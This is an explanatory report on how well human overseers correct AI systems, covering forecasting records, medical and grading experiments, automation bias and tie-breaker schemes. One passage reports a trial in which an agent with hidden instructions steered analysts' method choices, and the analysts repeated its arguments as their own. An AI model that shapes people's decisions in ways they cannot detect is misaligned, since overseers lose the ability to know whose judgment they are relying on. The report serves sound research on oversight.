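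People did better at predicting strength. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official forecasts beat every model 12 hours ahead and were about level with DeepMind at longer ranges. From 2023 to 2025, forecasters in both oceans were also better than the models they had in real time at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots within a day. Cangialosi and colleagues score these predictions by counting correct warnings as a share of all cases where rapid intensification was predicted or happened, so false alarms and missed events both lower the score. Most of those three years came before the centre used AI models, so the forecasters' advantage may not last. So far in 2026, a consensus model that corrects for its members' recent biases has had the smallest errors in predicting strength.

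Hurricane forecasters have more practice and better feedback than almost any other overseers, yet they still lost accuracy when they departed from the storm tracks predicted by the best model. They improved forecasts most by comparing models that disagreed and by watching for a rare, fast change that the models tended to underestimate.

### Political experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested people who had much worse feedback. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected almost 20 years of forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They estimated the probability of events such as a government falling or a country's economy growing faster. On average, their forecasts were little better than giving every outcome the same probability. Simple rules, such as predicting that nothing would change or that a recent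 trend would continue, did at least as well as the experts, and statistical models did clearly better.

Experts who explained most events with one big idea made worse forecasts than those who drew on several and often doubted themselves. Tetlock called the first group hedgehogs and the second foxes. The hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term questions in their own subject, where they knew enough to build a convincing story for almost any prediction.

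Tetlock later found people who could forecast well. In 2011 an American intelligence research agency started a forecasting tournament, and Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team of volunteers called the Good Judgment Project. After each year they grouped the most accurate 2% or so, whom they called superforecasters, into teams. Most superforecasters kept doing well in later years, which luck alone wouldn't explain.

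Superforecasters often began with a base rate, meaning how often similar events had happened before, and then adjusted it for the details of the case. They changed their forecasts often as news arrived, usually by small amounts. The sales planners tried to do the same, but with less discipline about how far to move. The project chose superforecasters by their scores, while companies and courts usually choose overseers by their job titles. So Tetlock's work shows that some people can improve on a simple rule, but it gives no reason to think that a particular official can.

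### AI and the best human forecasters

In 2024 the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI, but by the middle of 2026 they had little or no lead on the main public tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench asks AI systems questions based on regularly published data, such as share prices, and questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The top system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

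"Indistinguishable" means the test couldn't rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing that it was equal. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap like the one observed about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast*, mainly because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has since compared improving AI systems with that fixed sample. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions, although discussion and updating are central to how they usually forecast. The institute warns that its statistical method for comparing people and systems that answered different questions becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new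 round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

The company also considers the questions too easy. It cites the "market" questions on whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A system can answer these fairly well using sports statistics and climate data, but clients more often ask about unusual political events, for which there is little data.

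The third objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, was given prediction-market prices, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system relied heavily on market prices and did no better than the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the AI system gave it a little under 90%. The cut happened, but this is weak evidence for human judgement, because when an event occurs, a 90% forecast has a Brier score only 0.01 worse than a 100% forecast.

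A system that copies a good market price is still accurate, so copying alone is no reason to override it. Copying matters more when the overseer checks the system against the same market, because the two will agree and the overseer may mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest that avoids the frozen baseline by having people and bots answer the same new questions. In the spring 2026 round, which Wilson describes in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), ten professional forecasters had three days for each question and could discuss it, and the bots couldn't see their answers. Bots and professionals each formed a team by combining ten forecasters' predictions. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

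100 × ln(probability the bots gave to what happened ÷ probability the professionals gave to it).

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. A score of −20 means that if the professionals gave an 80% chance to something that happened, the bots gave it about 65%. The results have changed a lot in two years.

| Contest | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
| --- | --- |
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
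| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap of 0.26 is like the difference between forecasts of 80% and 79.8%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) finds it far too small to show that the professionals were better. Good Judgment's statement that Metaculus professionals lead "by a large margin" was true in mid-2025 but no longer is. Good Judgment's complaint that the questions are short-term still applies, since most resolve within months.

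Individual professionals did better than you would expect from the team score. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer contest. Adding more bots to a team didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08, so the company or agency choosing a system still has to find out which systems are good.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he withdraws that judgement and says intuition now seems less important to forecasting. People often use intuition in place of research that would take too long, and an AI system can do in half an hour what would take a person a week. For one question, the company's system read election results published in Amharic. The system can still be overconfident, misapply probability or fail to open a web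 page that a person could read. An unread page is a better reason to intervene than a general feeling that the forecast is too high, because an overseer can check for it quickly.

### Averaging two forecasts

When two forecasters are about equally accurate, neither has a good reason to overrule the other, but both can gain by splitting the difference. If they give probabilities p₁ and p₂, the Brier score of the average forecast is

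average of their two Brier scores − ((p₁ − p₂)/2)².

Suppose a professional forecasts 80%, a bot forecasts 60%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10. The average of the two forecasts, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09. This improvement of 0.01 is the same if the event doesn't happen, and it grows as the two forecasts move further apart.

Averaging two forecasts always gives a better Brier score than the average of the two forecasters' scores, but it may not beat the better forecaster. If one forecaster scores 0.147 and the other 0.055, the average of their scores is 0.101. For the averaged forecast to score below 0.055, the two forecasts would have to differ by about 43 percentage points on a typical question. An overseer who is much less accurate than the system would usually do better to leave its forecast alone.

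Those two scores come from a small experiment by the neuroscientist Vivienne Ming, who compared ordinary people, AI models and people using AI.

### People forecasting with AI

Earlier experiments had shown that AI advice makes people more accurate. In *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025), 991 people answered six forecasting questions. Those who could consult a strong language model were 24% to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker one that gave no numerical predictions. Even an assistant designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates helped. When the researchers left out one question with extreme results, the overconfident assistant improved accuracy by 29% and the other strong assistant by 41%. But the study compared people with other people, so its headline result doesn't show whether people improved on the model's own forecast.

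Ming (2026) made that comparison in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*. The main part of the pilot involved 78 adults in Berkeley, California, slightly more than half of them students, in 26 teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI and 14 each used one of four language models, but each person entered their own forecast. Each team answered ten of 30 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet real money on future events. The models also answered all 30 questions alone.

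Ming then grouped the people who had AI by how they had used it. Some mostly adopted the model's answer. Others used the model to check a guess they had already made. The rest reasoned back and forth with it, usually exploring what might make the forecast wrong while the model supplied data. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so answering 50% every time would score 25.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score × 100 |
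| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 35 | 14.7 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used AI to check a prior guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 3.8 |
| Polymarket prices | – | 3.5 |

Weighting the three groups by size gives an average score of about 13.6 for everyone who had AI. That is only slightly better than people alone and far worse than the 5.5 the models' forecasts would have scored if nobody had changed them.

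Even the people who mostly adopted the AI's answer scored 10.4, so they can't have been copying accurate forecasts exactly. They may have changed the numbers, or the model may have produced different forecasts in conversation than it did alone. Either way, a person who intends to defer can still lose much of the system's accuracy. Entering the system's forecast automatically would avoid this.

People who used AI to check a prior guess did worse on average than they would have by always answering 50%. Ming thinks the model reinforced their first opinion instead of leading them to question it. This complicates the advice to form a view before seeing a system's recommendation. An independent guess is useful if the overseer treats a different answer from the system as evidence against the guess, but it can do harm if they search the system's answer for support.

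The people who reasoned back and forth with the AI had an error of 3.8, lower than every model's but slightly higher than the market's 3.5. They scored much higher than the other AI users on questionnaires about intellectual humility, curiosity and seeing other people's perspectives. Among all AI users, general cognitive ability had almost no relation to accuracy.

The evidence for this result, which favors active oversight, is weak. The groups at the two extremes had nine people each. Ming sorted people after watching how they worked instead of telling them how to use the AI, so the careful forecasters might have done well with any method. Members of a team also worked together, so their results weren't independent. The difference between the best group and the models as a whole could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.06), and two of the four models were small. Ming calls the study preliminary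 and is preparing a larger replication that would assign people to a way of working where feasible.

Ming also tried a model that responded with questions instead of answers. In a separate group of 30 people, 30% reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% in the main study. The people who would otherwise have copied an answer did no better than people without AI, and nearly everyone disliked the model. If an agency hid its system's recommendation to make staff think harder, it could therefore lose more accuracy from most of them than it gained from a few.

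### When to adjust, and what happens without a score

The forecasting records support adjusting forecasts only in fairly limited cases. A planner who learns of a promotion, or a meteorologist who sees one model diverge from all the others, has a specific reason to change the forecast, but someone who merely finds the number surprising usually doesn't. Even people with a good reason should be wary of changing it too much, particularly towards the result they want. Someone about as accurate as the system should usually average their own forecast with the system's.

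These lessons apply only partly to many other decisions, because forecasting is a favourable setting for human judgement. A forecaster can move from 70% to 75% and lose little if the change was a mistake. A judge choosing between release and jail can't make such a small change, although adding a condition such as regular check-ins comes close. Forecasters also learn the outcome whatever they predicted, because a forecast doesn't change a hurricane's path, whereas a judge who jails a defendant doesn't learn what the defendant would have done if released.

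Feedback on accuracy doesn't guarantee improvement either. The sales planners could compare their forecasts with actual sales every month, but they remained too optimistic. To learn from the results, a company has to keep the system's original forecasts, compare them with the adjusted ones and report the difference separately for each kind of change. If it looks only at the final forecasts, it may blame the market for errors its planners caused.

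When the outcome is never observed, an agency can still check some of the facts behind an overseer's decision. If a judge detains someone because of a reported threat to a witness, the court can later check whether the threat took place. If a caseworker rejects a fraud score because two people share a name, the agency can check the records to see whether they do. Such checks can identify overseers who often get their facts wrong, but not those who give accurate facts too much weight. The planners made this second mistake when they correctly expected higher sales but raised the forecast too far.

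## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

The sales planners and hurricane forecasters chose which forecasts to change, so we can't tell from their records how they would have handled better or worse advice. Experiments can test this because researchers decide who sees a system's advice, and they can make some of it wrong on purpose and count how many people notice.

Most of these experiments compare people who use AI with people who work alone. But an institution that already has a system needs to know whether the system does better with an overseer than without one.

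### The averages

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a meta-analysis that updates itself, using AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the results. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size (Hedges' g) of 0.53. In the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, with an effect size of 0.35.

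Hedges' g lets researchers combine experiments that measured different things. It is

g = (average of the first group − average of the second) ÷ standard deviation,

with a small correction for experiments that had few participants. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread within a group. If doctors' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.53 means that doctors with AI score 5.3 points higher on average than doctors without it. A g of −0.35 means that they score 3.5 points lower than the better partner would alone.

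These two results are compatible. Suppose a doctor gets 60% of cases right and a system gets 80%. If the doctor follows the system most of the time and reaches 72%, the system has helped the doctor, but the doctor's overrides have made the decisions less accurate than the system's own. A doctor who always copied the system would also do better than one working alone, so doing better than people alone isn't evidence that the overrides helped.

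The loss rests on much less data than the gain. Vaccaro and colleagues had 1,955 results comparing people with and without AI, but only 171 of them, from 54 experiments, included the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrinks from 0.35 to 0.20. Researchers also pick the better partner after measuring both, and when the two score similarly, the higher score usually owes something to luck, which makes the standard slightly too hard to beat. Still, the loss is unlikely to be due to chance, because the same researchers had found one before in an almost entirely different set of experiments.

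### When the person is the stronger partner

The earlier work, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The loss occurred in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. When people created something, such as a text, the combination gained 0.19 on average, though that could have been due to chance.

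The 2024 results depended heavily on who was better alone. The pair did better than either partner by 0.46 when the person was better, but worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One group of researchers used the same design for several tasks, and two of those tasks show the difference. The last column below is calculated on the assumption that people and the AI made their errors independently.

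| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | At least one of them right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |

People captured most of the possible gain on the bird task, but on hotel reviews they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Stubbornness could also explain part of the pattern, since people who mostly keep their own answers lose more when the AI is better. But it can't explain why the human-AI pairs did better on birds than either partner alone. To do that, people must have known something about when to switch.

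It isn't clear whether this pattern holds for generative AI. In the 2026 analysis, as in the earlier experiments, people improved more on their solo performance when the AI was better than they were. But the analysis doesn't repeat the comparison that produced the 0.46 and the −0.54, so the best evidence that a stronger overseer improves a system still comes from experiments with older AI.

In an August 2026 article in the medical journal JAMA, reported by Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues use findings like these to argue that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, adding a person to correct its errors will probably make the results worse. This follows for an overseer who replaces the system's decisions in ordinary cases, but less clearly for one who can only stop a decision. A veto can improve results even when the overseer is less accurate than the system,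 if the errors it prevents are serious enough.

### Ignoring good advice

People can make a system's results worse by rejecting correct advice or by accepting incorrect advice. Psychologists documented the first error well before current AI systems existed. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had participants watch a statistical model make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether the model's or the person's future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person.

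Participants had seen the model make mistakes, and they judged it more harshly for them than they judged a person. Seeing a mistake is a poor reason to abandon a system, because nearly everyone who watches a good system for long will see one. A system that is right 90% of the time has an 88% chance of making at least one error in 20 decisions, while an overseer who is right 80% of the time would make four on average.

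The same thing happens in hospitals. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes clinicians who dismissed alerts and others who stopped trusting a system after seeing it make an error, even though its performance was still within the expected range. It also describes clinicians who accepted wrong recommendations.

Radiologists can underuse an AI system without disliking it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues asked professional radiologists to read X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's history. The history made their diagnoses more accurate, but the predictions didn't consistently help, because the radiologists gave them too little weight compared with their own reading and treated them as independent of that reading when both came from the same image.

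Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds, sees a shadow and puts the chance of pneumonia at 70%, and the AI also estimates 70%. If they used separate evidence, the radiologist should now be about 84% sure. If both relied on the same shadow, the radiologist's estimate should stay close to 70%. A radiologist who ignores this overlap becomes too confident when the two estimates agree, and one who also gives the AI too little weight learns too little when they differ. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

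Physicians using language models have also missed much of the possible gain. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 physicians. Those who could use OpenAI's GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who used the model may have scored lower than it did alone partly because of how they asked their questions, since the researchers wrote its instructions when it worked alone.

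### Accepting bad advice

To measure automation bias, researchers need to know when the advice is wrong, so they usually insert the errors themselves. Qazi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included training in critically evaluating AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

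Despite having taken the course, physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unchanged ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the group with flawed recommendations and 90.5% in the other group. Consulting ChatGPT was voluntary, and about 70% of the participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

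The 14-point difference overstates the bias, however. Physicians in the first group got correct advice on all six cases, while the others got it on three. A physician in the second group who recognised and ignored every error would still have had less good advice, and would probably have scored lower than someone in the first group. The trial would have needed a third group without AI to separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

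*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, tested whether people notice when a system that has been working well begins to fail. According to Neely (2026) in *A human in the loop is not a control*, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, then to 50% and finally to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly.

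The physicians' 58% accuracy in the last stage is less bad than it looks, because the AI was wrong every time and they had to override it to answer correctly. They therefore rejected its advice in more than half of the cases, yet most of them never said that it had got worse. They seem to have corrected individual cases without concluding that the AI had become less reliable. A person who reviews cases one at a time may find it hard to notice that a system has changed, even while disagreeing with it more and more often.

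A hospital could detect a drop in an AI system's reliability by counting how often its physicians disagree with the system. If a physician answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and the system's errors are independent of the physician's, the two will disagree in 26% of cases when the system is 90% reliable and in 44% when it is 60% reliable. After 100 cases, the hospital would be unlikely to mistake that increase for chance, and it wouldn't need any confirmed diagnoses. It would only need physicians to record their own answers before seeing the system's, perhaps for a random tenth of patients.

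Neely lists the study's limits. It tested one diagnostic skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and few real systems fail so abruptly. The researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in the last stage, which must have made the cases more confusing.

### Choices with no right answer

Many decisions that people now share with AI have no correct answer to check against. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin found a way to measure deference in such decisions. They ran a trial in 2026 for Anthropic, which makes the AI agent they used. They wanted to test the assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that an agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

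Fifty analysts who specialise in estimating cause and effect spent about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. They had to estimate how much an advice programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end the programme. To do this, they made four choices about method. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent, either of which experts could defend.

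For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for its side, never to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

When the agent favoured the first option, 86% of choices went to that option, compared with 14% when the agent favoured the second. The coin flip therefore moved the share by 72 percentage points, twice the difference between 86% and 50%. The simplest interpretation is that the analyst would have followed the agent either way in 72% of the choices, and in the other 28% would have chosen the same option regardless, agreeing with the agent half the time by chance.

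The evidence in this trial supported both options, so neither was wrong, and following the agent wasn't automation bias. An analyst who accepts a good argument for measuring yield per hectare, for example, hasn't made an error. The trial therefore can't show that the analysts relied on the agent too much. It does show that chance decided much of an analysis that appeared under an expert's name, and that another expert with the same data and different coin flips would often have reached a different result.

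The four choices about method also affected the final recommendation. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the analysts' recommendations knowing only which options the agent had favored in those choices, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent also separately favored one recommendation, but this had a much smaller effect, which may have been due to chance. A manager who reviewed only the final recommendation would therefore have missed most of the agent's influence.

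The analysts' accounts wouldn't have revealed it either. They mostly remembered their decisions correctly, and over half felt they had contributed more to the recommendation than the agent had. But when the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. An agency that asks its staff for written reasons may get the system's reasons instead of their own. To find out what staff think, it could ask them to choose a method before they start the agent, or have a second agent argue for the other option.

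KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the trial was small and that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. An effect of 72 points is too large for either fact to explain. The effect might be smaller if the choices mattered more to the analysts, since few people have strong feelings about an imaginary cooperative.

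### What the label "AI" changes

In most of these experiments, people reacted both to the advice and to the fact that it came from a machine. Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos separated the two in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026). Dolan (2026) describes the experiment in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. More than 1,300 Greek teachers graded a piece of student work in their own subject, with a checklist showing which parts were correct. They also saw a suggested score of five out of ten. Some read that an AI system had given the score, and others that a colleague had.

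The suggested score was always five, which was three points too low for teachers whose assigned work deserved an eight and three points too high for those whose assigned work deserved a two. When the score was too low, teachers who thought it came from an AI corrected it less, and their final grades were 22% further from the right answer than those of teachers who thought it came from a colleague. When the score was too high, its supposed source made no measurable difference.

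These teachers had rated AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, and most of them didn't want to use it for grading. The effect was strongest among younger, better educated and more technically confident teachers. Megalokonomou and colleagues think the harsh score made the AI seem rigorous. Whatever the reason, people's stated trust in AI is a poor guide to how they will use its advice. An agency can't assume that a sceptical caseworker will catch its system's errors, particularly if the errors look strict.

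Whether advice is labelled as coming from a person or an AI doesn't always affect how people use it. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed a specialist or an AI had written them. The Greek result for generous scores was similar. Because people have no general tendency to favour or reject machines, an institution can't rely on a single permanent correction and would have to test its own staff on the kinds of error its own system makes.

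### Judging first

The most common proposal for reducing automation bias is to have people form their own view before they see the system's answer, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. It is appealing because people's errors overlap more with a model's after they have seen its answers, as Shi and colleagues found.

In the heart-sound study, physicians who judged first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's answer first. In the last stage, when the AI was always wrong, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group. The study had only 48 physicians, so that gap may be partly chance, and the mismatched cues may have made their first impressions less accurate. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that judging first helps people resist a faulty system.

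Forming an opinion before seeing AI advice protects people only if they keep it when they should. In Anthropic's trial, when the agent argued against the side an analyst had already taken, its lean raised the chance that the analyst would switch by 53 percentage points. Ming's forecasting pilot found the opposite danger in people who used AI to confirm a guess they had already made. In both studies, the person who gave the first answer also had to settle a disagreement with the AI, and couldn't tell from that answer which of them was right.

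A small Japanese study, *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested asking for that judgement directly. It compared ten physicians who had to decide, case by case, whether to trust the system with ten who weren't asked to. The first group got 41.5% of diagnoses right and the second 46%, a difference that could easily be chance. Asking people to decide whether to trust a system helps only if they can tell when it is right, and these physicians' decisions about trust were correct only 61.5% of the time. They got 54.5% of diagnoses right when those decisions were correct and 20.8% when they weren't.

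### Warnings and nudges

Designers can try to show people when to doubt AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

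The traffic light reminded these physicians to pay attention and also gave them a second opinion on every recommendation, because its colour came from the average rating of three other language models from different developers. This second opinion is useful, but it will fail where the models make the same error, and models have many errors in common. In those cases, a green light could make physicians less careful than they would be with no light.

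The trial can't show which part of the nudge worked, but *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) gives a reason to credit the ratings of individual cases. It discusses a study in which 272 people made decisions with one of five descriptions of an AI's performance. People made better decisions when told how the AI had done on similar earlier cases, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Telling them its overall accuracy, the most common approach in practice, didn't improve their decisions.

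An overseer can't learn from an overall figure which cases the system handles badly. The participants who made better decisions didn't feel they understood the system any better, so asking users whether a display is helpful would be a poor way to choose one.

Another common remedy is to have the AI explain its answers, and the evidence on this has changed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that adding explanations made no measurable difference, but in the 2026 one, people gained more over working alone when the AI explained its answers. Generative AI may give better explanations than older systems did, but the experiments with explanations may also differ from the others in other ways. Persuasive explanations also carry a risk, since they are what moved the analysts in Anthropic's trial.

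### Adding a tie-breaker

If people are bad at settling their own disagreements with a machine, an institution can have someone else settle them. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose that a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their decision stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case and that answer is final, so the AI's decision is overridden only when two people independently reject it.

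If the system is right 90% of the time, people are right 80% of the time, and all of them make errors independently, two people will correct the system in 6.4% of cases and wrongly overrule it in 3.6%, raising accuracy to 92.8%. A majority vote of three people would be right in 89.6% of cases. The tree needs an average of 1.26 people per case, while the vote needs 2.32 even if the third person votes only to break a tie.

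In general, if each person is right with probability h and the system with probability a, the tree does better than the system alone when

(h ÷ (1 − h))² > a ÷ (1 − a).

With these numbers, the left side is 16 and the right side is 9. One person who is right 80% of the time is not justified in overriding a system that is right 90% of the time whenever they disagree, but two such people who reached the same answer separately are.

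But people often make the same mistakes. In this example, two people are both wrong in 4% of cases if their errors are independent. If both are wrong in more than 7.5% of cases, which takes a correlation of only about 0.22 between their errors, the tree becomes less accurate than the system alone. The errors of two doctors who learned from the same textbook might easily be that correlated.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and whether defendants were arrested again. The tree was more accurate than a three-person vote in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But it was always less accurate than the machine alone, even in the rearrest data, where the machine was only slightly better than people. In five of the six datasets, people agreed with one another more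 than they agreed with the machine.

On this evidence, an institution that cares only about accuracy would do better to let the machine decide. The tree is useful where the law or the public requires a person to approve every decision, because it loses less accuracy than the other arrangements. European guidelines, for example, recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram. A clinic that had one radiologist and an AI read each mammogram, and called in a second radiologist only when they disagreed, would save a good deal of radiologists' time.

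A clinic could also choose which errors to avoid, which an ordinary majority vote doesn't allow. If it sets the AI to flag nearly every image as possible cancer, a patient gets the all-clear only when two doctors separately judge the image harmless. A bank more worried about bad loans than missed business could set its system the other way.

The tree hasn't been tested with people who are actually working within it. Berger and colleagues combined answers that participants had already given separately, so no participant knew that their judgement might decide a case. A doctor who knows that the second reader sees only disputed images might start to guess what the AI will say.

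### Stakes, private information and practice

The physicians in Pakistan diagnosed written cases, so their mistakes harmed no patients. Real consequences might make overseers more careful, but overseers at work can also be blamed for departing from a recommendation, and they usually have less time. Neely doubts that a credit officer or a claims assessor who approves dozens of outputs a day would do better than physicians who knew they were being tested. Errors are also rarer in practice. The physicians in the two ChatGPT trials could encounter an error in half of their cases, while a caseworker might approve a hundred correct payments before seeing a wrong one.

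Neely suggests that institutions test their own reviewers by slipping known errors into ordinary work and counting how many the reviewers catch. The institutions should also count how many correct decisions the same reviewers reject. The veto rule needs both rates, and a reviewer who catches every planted error by rejecting half of all decisions may do more harm than good.

The experiments also leave out most private information, because researchers usually give the person and the AI the same case to make the comparison fair. This removes the best reason for an override. Agarwal and colleagues are an exception, and their radiologists benefited from the patient's history but not from the AI's predictions. The average loss of 0.35 may therefore be too high for a nurse who can see that the patient has turned grey, but about right for a caseworker who sees only the file the system has already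 processed.

Participants rarely have time to learn how a system behaves. The physicians saw six cases, and the analysts worked with their agent for about an hour. The 2026 meta-analysis found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants, so some of the results may reflect inexperience with the task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their estimates don't show what happens to learning or skill over longer periods. Someone who uses the same system every day and hears how its cases turned out could learn where it tends to fail. A radiologist might find after two years that it misses small fractures near the wrist, and then have to relearn its weaknesses after an update.

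## Whether people and machines know when they are likely to be wrong

Overseers improve a system's decisions by overriding it when it is wrong and they are right. They can't know in advance which cases those are, so they rely on their own confidence and sometimes on the system's stated confidence. Either kind of confidence helps only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

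Suppose two judges each decide 100 cases and get 80 right. Judge A is 95% sure in half of the cases and 65% sure in the other half, and is right that often in each half. Judge B is 80% sure every time. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that each is right as often as their confidence implies. But only Judge A's confidence helps identify which decisions are wrong, since 17 or 18 of A's 20 mistakes are in the half where A felt less sure.

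This is a difference in metacognitive sensitivity, or how well someone's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Researchers often measure it with the area under the curve, or AUC. If you pick one of a judge's right answers and one of their wrong answers at random, the AUC is the probability that the judge was more confident in the right one, counting a tie as half. Judge A has an AUC of 0.73, while Judge B's is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

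Judge A can therefore improve on a system that is right 90% of the time by overriding it only in clear cases, as the earlier overseer did. Judge B cannot tell which decisions to replace, and so should not override any of them.

Suppose a third judge, C, is 99% sure where A is 95% sure, and 90% sure where A is 65% sure. C is overconfident but has the same AUC as A, because AUC depends only on the order of the confidence ratings. A court with good records could learn to read C's "90%" as 65%. Similarly, Li and Steyvers (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that developers can often correct an AI system's calibration afterwards by converting its scores, but usually have to change its design or training to improve its sensitivity.

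### Overconfidence

People are overconfident on average, but how much depends on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "hard-easy effect", known to psychologists since the 1970s, in which people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. The simplest explanation is that people adjust their confidence too little for difficulty.

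For example, a judge might get 60% of hard cases and all of the easy ones right, but feel 70% sure in the hard cases and 90% sure in the easy ones. With equal numbers of each, the judge's average confidence and average accuracy are both 80%. But if a system gets 65% of the hard cases right, the judge will feel entitled to override it in those cases, even though the system is more accurate.

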